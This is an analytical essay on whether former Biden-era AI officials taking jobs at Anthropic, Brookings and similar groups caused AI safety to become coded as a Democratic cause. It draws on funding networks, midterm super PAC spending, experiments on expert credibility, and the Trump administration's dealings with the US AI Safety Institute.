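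Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) is the best-known description of that network. Open Philanthropy, funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave CSET $55 million before the center opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. In spring 2023 it gave RAND, a large research institute that advises the government, $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity. It also made several grants to the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank.

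The Horizon Institute for Public Service drew the most criticism. It pays technology specialists to work for a time in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows. Horizon said it did not direct fellows to particular offices or choose them for their views on AI. But Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the program would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, while also saying that it valued ideological diversity.

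The network had ties to both parties by the staff test. Politico described Horizon fellows in the offices of two Democratic senators, Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The network's more senior ties were to Democrats. Jason Matheny left CSET for Biden's White House before he took over RAND, and Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, had worked with him in the White House. A fellowship in a senator's office is a much weaker tie than a White House post, especially when the office isn't paying the fellow.

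The network's positions did not match either party's in 2023. Alstott said he had shared a proposal for licensing advanced AI systems with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had already put a licensing plan before the Senate.

The case for calling the network Democratic rests mainly on its donor and the movement's politics. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* describes Moskovitz as a Democratic donor, but his personal gifts don't show that his foundation chose grantees by party. A limit on grants to right-of-center groups would be much stronger evidence, because it would affect the work itself. The grants Politico described don't show whether the foundation has ever had one.

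*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which about 70% of effective altruists leaned left. The survey is decent evidence about its respondents but much weaker evidence about a former official at RAND or CSET, who may have no interest in effective altruism. Leaning left also does not mean working for the Democratic Party. Effective altruists are young and highly educated, with an average age of about 32, and many organizations that recruit such people would probably lean left too.

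Trump administration officials have denounced effective altruism, but some of its harshest critics are on the left. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, a New Republic article, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it helped them justify hoarding wealth. In 2023, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, dismissed the movement's fears about AI as "speculative science fiction". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing could entrench a few large AI companies. She also worried that the focus on future catastrophe would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and weakened privacy.

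Critics of the funding network built a rival one. In September 2023, groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen held a Capitol Hill briefing on the harm that existing AI systems were doing to civil rights, which the Democratic senator Cory Booker attended. So much opposition from within the Democratic coalition suggests that the funding network has a left-leaning membership but its own agenda, which cuts across the parties, and is not simply part of that coalition. A Republican official who has read only about Moskovitz and Matheny could still reasonably see the network as Democratic.

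### Anthropic

Anthropic is the hardest employer to classify, and it matters more than the others because the AI Safety Institute's first director went to work there. It had close ties to the funding network. Moskovitz was an early investor, and in 2023 an Open Philanthropy officer, Luke Muehlhauser, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

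The staff test supports the view that Anthropic is aligned with Democrats. The Daily Beast concluded, half-jokingly, that Democrats now had an AI company of their own. It reported that, besides Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic had hired Benjamin Merkel, Biden's former Senate liaison, and taken on Ben Buchanan as an adviser. Reed Hastings, who had given Democrats more than $20 million in a few years, joined its board.

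In June 2025 Anthropic came close to hiring a Republican as its top government relations official. The Information reported that the company had searched for months, and that its earlier hiring of Biden staff had annoyed people working on AI in the Trump administration. After further discussion, Anthropic dropped the candidate and promoted Sarah Heck, an employee who had worked in the Obama administration. The company therefore chose not to put a Republican in its most visible political post when it could have. Its reason is not public, and promoting an insider is an ordinary decision.

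Anthropic has also hired from the Trump side, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* reports that in October 2025 he answered White House criticism by listing ways the company and the administration agreed. He said Anthropic had hired senior former Trump officials, held federal contracts and publicly supported the president's AI action plan. He was defending his company, and Axios names none of the officials, so it is hard to compare them with the Biden hires in number or seniority. Even so, anyone who counts only the Democrats will overestimate how partisan the company is.

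A comparison with OpenAI also weakens the case for judging a company's partisanship by its staff. The Revolving Door Project found more former Biden officials at OpenAI than at Anthropic, yet The Daily Beast put OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the Republican side, partly because he had accompanied Trump to the Middle East. The raw totals aren't adjusted for the size of each company or the jobs people do there. But if employing former Biden officials made a company Democratic, the label would fit OpenAI at least as well as Anthropic.

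The companies' relations with the administration probably explain more. Anthropic opposed an attempt in Congress to impose a ten-year block on state AI laws, and it supported California's efforts to regulate AI. Amodei said he preferred one national standard, as the administration did, but would not wait for Congress to write it (Axios). Anthropic disagrees with the White House on an issue the White House cares about, but this is not evidence that it agrees with Democrats on taxes, immigration or anything else that divides the parties.

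In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI rules and supports candidates of both parties through associated committees. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only donor the nonprofit had disclosed as of February. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Amodei separately gave $1 million to the associated committees, and that Anthropic stipulated that its own money not go to elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a restricted gift can free other money for campaigning.

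Anthropic has many former Democratic officials in visible posts and has paid for a campaign that opposes the administration on AI regulation, but it does not look like a party organization. A fair-minded Republican could decide that the former officials it employs are opponents on AI regulation and still trust them to run a test for biological weapons risk, though one who relies on the hiring record and the company's quarrels with the White House probably would not.

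### Public First and Leading the Future

Anthropic gave to one of two networks spending heavily against each other in the 2026 midterms. The other, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation and the removal of stricter state laws. Both are built around super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The idea came from the cryptocurrency industry, which used a super PAC in 2024 to reward friends and punish opponents in both parties.

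The table compares the two networks. The information on their structure comes from Citation Needed, a project of the writer Molly White, and the spending and results come from a syndicated account that NDTV Profit published soon after the election.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stronger AI safeguards | Light federal rules that override state laws |
| Democratic arm | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Think Big |
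| Republican arm | Defending Our Values | American Mission |
| Associated nonprofit | Public First Action | Build American AI |
| Prominent donors | Anthropic (to the nonprofit), Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman |
| Midterm spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |

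The spending totals are uncertain. Public First reported its own total, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites White's lower count of $79 million for AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The higher totals may include state races and other costs that her count leaves out.

Having an arm for each party is some evidence that a network is not aligned with either, but one arm could be much larger than the other. Leading the Future funded its arms equally, giving Think Big and American Mission $5 million each in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026) and $10 million each in the second (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). By July it had spent $7.2 million supporting Democrats, $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $8 million opposing Democrats and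 nothing opposing Republicans (Citation Needed).

Nearly all of what Leading the Future had spent against Democrats went to one Democratic primary, so the spending doesn't show partisanship. The network spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, in the race for a House seat in Manhattan. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, making the race the most expensive contest between the networks. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

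Opponents gave Leading the Future a party label anyway. In April 2026, Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, urged Democrats to disavow the network's support because "Donald Trump's biggest backers" had funded it. Critics make the same argument about Moskovitz and effective altruism, with the parties reversed. Tech Oversight's argument became somewhat stronger in October, when the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from the network and said he would not donate again.

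Each group also backed winning candidates from both parties. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, Democrats who had written AI laws in California and Colorado, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who had introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Leading the Future supported Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who wanted federal guardrails for AI. It also spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and he came out in favor of state AI rules that the group's funders opposed (NDTV Profit).

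Leading the Future's higher success rate is not good evidence that voters preferred its views, because the network supported many candidates in safe seats, where its money was unlikely to decide the result. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. In its biggest such race, Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost her Senate race in South Carolina. Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan reports. Democrats won both chambers that year, so those defeats may have had little to do with AI.

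An employer may become associated with one side only after a former official has joined it. Kelly joined Anthropic in 2025, before the company gave anything to Public First Action. By late 2026, without having changed jobs, she was working for one of the main backers of a campaign against the administration's approach to AI regulation. Anyone inferring her politics from the move should judge Anthropic as it was when she joined.

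## How an expert's affiliation changes what people believe

An employer's name can affect how readers judge a former official's work, even when they are wrong about the employer's politics. Credibility experiments measure this effect by randomly varying what participants are told about a source. The experiments described here concern subjects such as wages, vaccines and climate change rather than AI. But the participants in two of them were government officials, whose judgement matters more to a former official's prospects than the public's does.

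### The name on a policy study

The experiment closest to a former official's situation is Carey Doberstein's *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2017). Doberstein, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, asked policy analysts in the provincial government to read excerpts from studies by universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The studies were about the minimum wage and income splitting, which lets couples share income for tax purposes. Half of the analysts saw the excerpts with their true authors, and the other half saw them with the authors switched at random. All of the analysts rated each excerpt on a four-step scale from "very credible" to "not credible at all".

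In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein reports that a paper by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, got the lowest average rating of all the minimum wage studies when it carried the institute's name. When analysts believed that University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds that they would choose a higher rating rose by nearly 300%. The odds of a higher rating fell by 68% when a paper by Toronto economists carried the name of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank.

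A 300% rise in odds is large, but it doesn't mean that four times as many people believed the paper. If, for example, 40% of analysts would call it at least somewhat credible under the Fraser Institute's name, the odds are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. Multiplying them by four gives about 2.7, a probability of roughly 73%. In this hypothetical case, the university's name would persuade about a third of all the analysts, even though the text is the same.

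Doberstein repeated the experiment in three more provinces, and his conference paper *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2016) reports a total of 701 analysts across all four. Analysts again rated academic research highest, think tanks next and advocacy groups lowest. Doberstein's *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) adds that analysts found sources much less credible when they saw them as more ideological.

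On this evidence, a former testing official who wants career civil servants to read her work would do better with a university affiliation than a think tank one. But the experiment doesn't demonstrate partisan coding. Left-leaning and right-leaning names both lowered the ratings, so the analysts may simply have discounted anyone they took for an advocate. Doberstein thinks it was sensible to consider the source, since much think tank research is advocacy, but that the analysts gave it too much weight and may not have scrutinized academic work enough.

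Officials also ignore some facts about a messenger. *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge* (Hawkins) describes a trial of different messages meant to interest more than 2,000 Peruvian government officials in a website summarizing development research. The officials responded far better to students from the United States than to Peruvian students, but the messenger's gender made no difference. Telling them that other officials were interested didn't help either. The fact that a think tank's name matters to officials therefore doesn't show that a funder's name or a former employer does.

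### An endorsement from *Nature*

An explicitly partisan cue can do more damage. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how Americans reacted to learning that the scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 adults online. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design. He then compared the answers of the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Trump.

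The table gives the effect of reading about the endorsement in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. "No clear effect" means the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | No clear effect |
| Asked for *Nature*'s article on vaccines | −0.29 | No clear effect |
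| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | No clear effect |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | No clear effect |
| Climate scientists agree on human-caused change | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Human-caused climate change is real | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Trump supporters who hadn't read about the endorsement rated *Nature*'s knowledge 0.39 standard deviations lower than Biden supporters did. The endorsement widened that gap to about 1.35 standard deviations, and nearly all of the change came from Trump supporters. An expert who takes a side may not gain enough approval from her own side to offset what she loses with the other.

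The distrust also affected what people chose to read. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered participants articles from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic and news sites on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the visual design asked for *Nature*'s article. Learning of the endorsement cut that by 14 percentage points. These readers could easily choose another source. A government looking for people who can test AI models for dangerous abilities has fewer alternatives, so it may be slower to turn an expert away.

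Trust in American scientists in general also fell, but only 15% to 25% as much as trust in *Nature*. Zhang cautions that even this spillover may be limited to famous journals, which people may treat as representative of science as a whole. A former official at Brookings probably doesn't represent AI testing in the same way, though the first director of the AI Safety Institute might, because so few other people have a public reputation in the field.

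The last two rows show that people can distrust a source without rejecting what it tells them. Zhang showed all participants a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Some had read about the journal's endorsement of Biden, and he reminded them of it here, but they were no less likely than the others to believe the statement. This may not carry over to AI, because people have less besides the source to go on when a question is unfamiliar. Most Americans had made up their minds about climate change long before 2021, but very few can have a settled view on whether a particular model could help someone build a weapon.

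Trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement not at all likely as among those who were sure it had happened. This fits the idea that they were learning something about the journal, much as an observer revises her view of an office when its staff leave for politically aligned groups. It also suggests that joining a Democratic group would most reduce Republicans' trust in officials they had considered neutral, and would do little further damage to those they already considered Democrats.

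Zhang's experiment shows how such an endorsement can affect people who learn of it, but not how much it damaged *Nature* in the country at large. He also questioned each person only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasted days or years.

### Advocacy without a party

Former officials recommend policies more often than they endorse candidates, and recommending policies seems much safer. John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues tested this with 1,235 Americans in 2014 and published the results in 2017. *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, an article in The Conversation by one of the co-authors, explains the design. Participants read a short biography of a fictional scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. In the mildest version, Wilson reported a finding about carbon dioxide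 levels. In others, he urged action on climate change or argued for a particular policy.

Wilson's credibility barely changed, even when he called for limits on emissions from coal-fired power plants. It fell only when he proposed building more nuclear plants, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes that loss as slight. The posts did not noticeably harm the standing of scientists in general either.

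Of these studies, Kotcher's is the strongest evidence against the claim that affiliation and advocacy harm credibility. Zhang reconciles it with his own study by arguing that supporting a policy is a milder form of advocacy than telling people how to vote. Kotcher's participants also rated every post as more scientific than political. His experiment therefore shows that an expert can recommend policies without looking partisan, but it doesn't show that she would keep her credibility if she did look partisan.

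Conservatives in the study found Wilson less credible than other participants did, whether or not he advocated anything. Some Republicans may likewise discount a former AI official's advice no matter how carefully she chooses her next employer. If so, observers could easily blame her new job for distrust that existed before she took it.

An expert's credibility may depend more on what she proposes than on whether she proposes anything. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) gave 2,453 adults statements by a scientist on four topics. Some statements proposed a controversial solution, and others only gave information. According to the figures in Beall and colleagues' *Correction* (2019), proposing a controversial solution for flu lowered the scientist's credibility by 0.38 on the study's measure, while proposing one for severe weather raised it by 0.26. For climate change,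 the most politically divisive of the four topics, the difference was almost exactly zero.

The subject of a warning can also affect how people see an expert's politics. In *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (Vraga, Myers and colleagues, 2018), 808 adults read an opinion article in which Wilson warned about one of four dangers without proposing a remedy. Liberals revised their view of his politics most when he warned about marijuana, a danger that conservatives tend to take more seriously. Conservatives' view of his politics depended less on the topic. A former official who warns about AI without proposing a remedy could also start to look partisan, though presumably only to people who already link the warning with a party.

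Open political expression hurts a scientist's reputation more than the mild advocacy Kotcher studied. In *Politicized scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg analyzed Twitter posts by 98,000 scientists from 2016 to 2022 and found a good deal of political comment. They also showed invented academic profiles with different political leanings to 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists. Participants found politically neutral scientists the most credible, and scientists lost more credibility as their political posts became stronger.

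The University of Bath's *Political posts on X could harm academics' credibility, new study finds* describes an earlier experiment in which 1,700 Americans rated each academic's credibility from 1 to 10 and reported how willing they were to read an opinion piece by that person. Alabrese and colleagues found that, besides lowering credibility ratings, political posts made people less willing to read a scientist's work, especially people who disagreed with the posts.

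People can tell what a scientist thinks of Trump from a social media post attacking him, but they have to guess what an engineer thinks of him from a job at Anthropic. If people respond to the strength of the political signal, as these results suggest, an ordinary research job should hurt a former official's credibility less than a seat on the advisory council of the American Innovation Policy Forum. The official could still lose that advantage by writing a few angry posts.

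### What politicians cite and whom they trust

Most of these experiments tested the public, but legislators and their staff will decide whether to restore the government's testing capacity. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examines which research politicians use. It uses a database of scientific papers to identify the research cited in 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing documents and in 191,118 documents from 121 ideological think tanks.

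Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones. Committees cover different subjects, which could distort the comparison, so Furnas and colleagues also followed committees as party control changed. When Democrats took over from Republicans, a committee's documents gained an average of 196 scientific citations in the next two-year Congress.

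The parties also cited different papers. Of the papers that committee documents cited at least twice, 31% were cited by both parties. If party had made no difference to citations, the figure would have been about 59%. The gap was wider among think tanks, where the overlap was 21% against an expected 51%.

Citation counts are weak evidence about affiliation because they can't show whether an organization passed over a study because it distrusted the authors or because the study addressed a different question. For example, the Urban Institute, on the left, and the Employment Policies Institute, on the right, each published a paper on the minimum wage. Between them they cited 62 scientific papers and had only one in common. The Urban Institute mostly cited research on who gains and who loses from a higher minimum wage, while the Employment Policies Institute cited research on jobs. Each may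 have chosen the studies that answered its own question, regardless of who wrote them.

Furnas and colleagues measured trust more directly by surveying about 3,500 people in and around government, including congressional staff, civil servants and lobbyists. Among Democrats, 96% at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans. Forty-four percent of Democrats trusted them completely, compared with 10% of Republicans. In both parties, respondents trusted scientists more than the party's likely voters did. A Republican aide therefore probably starts out trusting scientists more than the typical Trump supporter in Zhang's experiment, but might lose that trust just as quickly.

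Computer science research, which includes most AI testing, is especially unlikely to be cited by both parties. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that both parties cited the same computer science papers only 20% to 25% as often as chance would predict, compared with about 50% for economics papers.

In Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers*, Furnas observed that the more political a topic is, the more partisan the science seems to be. Computer science doesn't fit that pattern well, since the congressional documents end in early 2021, before AI safety had become much of a political issue. The age of the research may be part of the explanation. Papers that both parties cite tend to be older and to have far more scientific citations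 than the rest, while research on testing advanced AI models is recent and has had little time to gather citations. Much of it might fail to reach both parties even if none of its authors had ever worked for Biden.

### From one survey to a career

Doberstein's result probably applies to career staff at NIST or the Department of Commerce, who read outside research much as analysts in British Columbia do. Zhang's result applies best to a former official who openly backs a party, and rather poorly to one who takes a job at Brookings, since taking a job there is not a political endorsement.

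All the participants in these experiments were judging strangers. A Republican senator's aide may have worked with the former official for two years, read her test results and seen whether her warnings came true. The official's new employer should affect the aide's opinion less than that of someone who knows nothing else about her. But the experiments showed people a cue only once or twice, while in real politics a hostile activist can repeat it for years, and aides hear it from colleagues as well as from the news. The experiments could therefore overstate the harm among people who know an official and understate it among those who know her only by reputation.

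Surveys of an expert's credibility measure belief, but hiring decisions depend on more than that. Whatever Army Secretary Dan Driscoll thought of Jen Easterly's competence, keeping her at West Point would have meant a public fight with the president's supporters. An appointee who privately trusts a former AI official may turn her down to avoid a similar fight, and that would not show up in a survey of her credibility.

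Another difference is that the Canadian experiment assigned names to texts at random, whereas officials choose their employers. The text stayed the same when the name changed, so any loss of credibility came from the name alone. A real expert's work may change after she joins a company with something to sell or a foundation with a cause, so readers who then trust her less are not necessarily making a mistake.

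A more direct experiment would give Republican and Democratic congressional aides the same short memo on whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. The author would always be a former government tester, but her current employer would vary at random among a state university, Brookings, Anthropic and the American Innovation Policy Forum. A month later, the researchers would invite the aides to a briefing by the same author and record who came.

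If Republican aides rated the memo about the same under all four employers and were just as likely to attend the briefing, that would be strong evidence against the claim that affiliation harms credibility. If aides from both parties marked the memo down equally when it carried Brookings' name, affiliation would matter, but not because of partisan coding. If Republicans marked it down at first but came to the briefing anyway, the harm would be real but probably too brief to affect a decision about restoring the testing office years later.

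## Whether the departures caused the partisan coding of AI safety

An employer's name can change how people judge an expert, but that doesn't prove that former officials' new jobs made AI safety look partisan. For that to be true, Biden's officials must have left the government and joined Anthropic or other organizations that Republicans disliked, and Republicans must have noticed this before they came to see the whole subject as a Democratic one.

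If the departures caused the partisan coding, most complaints that AI safety is partisan should date from after January 2025, and the people complaining should often mention where the officials went. The administration should also prove warier of people who worked for Biden than of experts who never did.

### Complaints before the officials left

On 14 December 2023, three Democratic and three Republican leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about the new AI Safety Institute, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). They objected that NIST planned to give research grants to outside groups without announcing a competition. They also complained that AI safety groups often "hide behind secrecy" and disagree on basic definitions.

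The lawmakers didn't name the groups. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a news report from that month, cites two unnamed people who identified one of them as RAND. Both said the committee was worried about RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy and its growing focus on existential risk. Links to effective altruism were therefore already reducing Congress's trust in AI safety researchers a year before Biden's officials left. But Democrats shared the distrust, so it was not partisan coding.

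The signers did not turn against the institute either. In February 2024 three of them, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrats Zoe Lofgren and Haley Stevens, joined other members of both parties in requesting an additional $10 million for it, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024). Later that year the Republican-chaired committee approved a bill for a federal center to evaluate the safety of AI systems, as Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* reports.

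Paul Christiano's appointment drew a similar complaint from inside the government. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* described employees who feared that his association with effective altruism and its concern for the far future would compromise the institute's objectivity. Some had allegedly threatened to resign. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers that Biden had assigned to the institute.

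The evidence for a staff revolt is thin. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* calls the VentureBeat story controversial and notes that it relied on two anonymous sources. If the story was accurate, the employees distrusted a movement, and their objection to a Democratic commerce secretary's choice is hard to read as a complaint about Democrats.

In their July 2024 national platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI and said that it imposed radical left-wing ideas on the technology. Trump repealed the order on the first day of his second term, according to the Associated Press article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. The party had labeled the main federal policy on AI safety as left-wing six months before the officials who wrote it left government.

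### The first fourteen months after the departures

The new administration also began to change the institute's vocabulary before officials' careers after leaving could have influenced it much. In early March 2025, the month after Elizabeth Kelly left, NIST sent a revised agreement to the institute's outside research partners. The agreement removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of partners and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", according to *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*.

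The complaint about bias concerned what AI models say and had little to do with tests for weapons risks. *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion article, traces the same complaint through a later executive order against "woke AI", which linked models' safety and moderation policies to a left-wing agenda. Because people use "safety" for both moderation and weapons-risk testing, a Republican who objected to moderation could easily come to distrust the testers too.

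The administration's distrust, or at least its indifference, also explains some of the departures, and in these cases it came before the experts took their next jobs. Political Wire's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired by Biden* (2025) quotes a report that the new administration quickly pushed out most of the AI experts hired under Biden. They had worked on projects such as shortening Social Security waits and simplifying tax filing, so the administration probably didn't object to their subject. According to the same report, agencies were soon looking for workers with the same experience.

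In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to a company's own advantage, so Sacks was accusing Anthropic of self-interest rather than loyalty to Democrats. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought the charge was convenient for Anthropic's rivals and wrong about Clark, whose fears he considered sincere.

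Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further that week. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, paraphrases him as saying that the effective altruist and AI safety lobby had traditionally been allied with the left and was angry about its lost influence. This is the earliest clear case on record of a senior Trump official placing the field itself, and not just a policy, on the opposing political side.

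Krishnan spoke nine months after the change of government, which fits the causal claim. But an alliance he called traditional must have existed before the departures. His immediate grievance was that safety groups were trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California, where Anthropic had just supported a new law. Nolan notes that Amodei had also once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". Krishnan had plenty of reasons to consider Anthropic an opponent besides whom it employed.

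On 1 March 2026, Sacks responded to an old video in which the investor Marc Andreessen claimed that Biden's officials had wanted to limit AI to two or three big companies. Sacks agreed, asked his followers to guess where Biden's AI staff had gone to work, and told them it was Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, reported that the post received nearly 60 million views.

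Two days earlier, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Kelly's move was about a year old by then, and Sacks seems to have brought up this already familiar fact because it was useful in the new dispute. But The Information's account suggests that Anthropic's hiring of Biden staff had annoyed Trump's AI team by around mid-2025, well before the Pentagon dispute. That is the best evidence that the moves themselves did some damage, though it describes damage to Anthropic rather than to AI safety as a subject.

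### Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Department of Commerce chose Collin Burns, a researcher, to direct CAISI. His case is a useful test because he had worked at Anthropic, and before that at OpenAI, but had never been a Biden official.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. Duncan says in the Washington Post report *Sources* that the White House pushed Burns out after four days in the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which summarizes the Post's reporting, says the White House did so after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic.

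Mitchell (2026) gave a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, published in the Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet. She reported that the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

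The two versions may not differ much on timing, since Burns could have been four days into the job and still onboarding. They disagree more about who made the decision and why. In the Post's version, the White House overruled the Commerce Department because of Burns's former employer, while in the Daily Signal's, the department reversed its own decision without saying why.

The Post's version fits the other evidence better. According to a note under Mitchell's article, an earlier version said Burns would leave CAISI, which suggests that Burns had already started there. Seven months later, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) also described a director who was hired and then fired within days, though it may have relied on the Post. Mitchell's July report on Fall's resignation still said only that the administration "had initially picked" Burns. The motive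 remains unsettled because the only evidence for it comes from the Post's unnamed sources.

The White House was still open to contact with Anthropic at the time, even though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk after it declined to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. On 17 April, Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, planned to meet Amodei about Mythos, the company's powerful new model. The National Security Agency was reportedly already using Mythos. The administration would deal with Anthropic when it needed something, but apparently didn't want a former Anthropic researcher in charge of testing.

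If the Post is right, an association with Anthropic was enough for Burns to lose a government job, even though he had never worked for Biden. Christiano had joined the institute under Biden and was still advising it under Trump. If working for Biden made an expert unacceptable, the White House should have objected to Christiano before Burns. The comparison is imperfect because a director attracts far more attention than an adviser.

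The departures could still have hurt Burns indirectly if Biden's former staff had made Anthropic look Democratic and he suffered for the company's reputation. But OpenAI, which employed more former Biden officials than Anthropic did, was also on his résumé, and neither account suggests that anyone objected to that. The obvious difference between the companies is that Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon.

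The choice of director may also have had a nonpartisan explanation. The director of CAISI oversees tests of models from Anthropic and its competitors, so even a White House indifferent to party might hesitate to give the job to someone who had just left Anthropic. Fall, the replacement, was a scientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. On this explanation, the administration still wanted scientific expertise but felt safer with someone it knew.

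### The campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026, Amodei and other AI executives called for slower development of the most advanced models. Trump responded on 14 September by calling the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Around the same time, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) also reports that Emil Michael, a defense under secretary, traced the push for AI safety to an ideology he called "pretty dystopian". Sacks, by then an outside adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

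Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, wrote that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, wrote that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer and a Trump ally, compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

The following week, Axios obtained a memo that was circulating in the White House, written by a Trump political adviser who didn't work there. The adviser accused effective altruists of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", the latter a reference to the movement's interest in animal welfare. The adviser listed Amodei and his sister Daniela among the builders of the movement's network, although both deny being effective altruists. The adviser also brought up abortion,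 veganism and the convicted cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried.

The passages that Axios quotes from the memo don't mention former officials. They make AI safety look foreign to conservatives by tying it to other causes conservatives dislike. This form of partisan coding would work just as well if every Biden official had retired. Hegseth's complaint, as Forlini quotes it, was that effective altruists used "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the military, which restates the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

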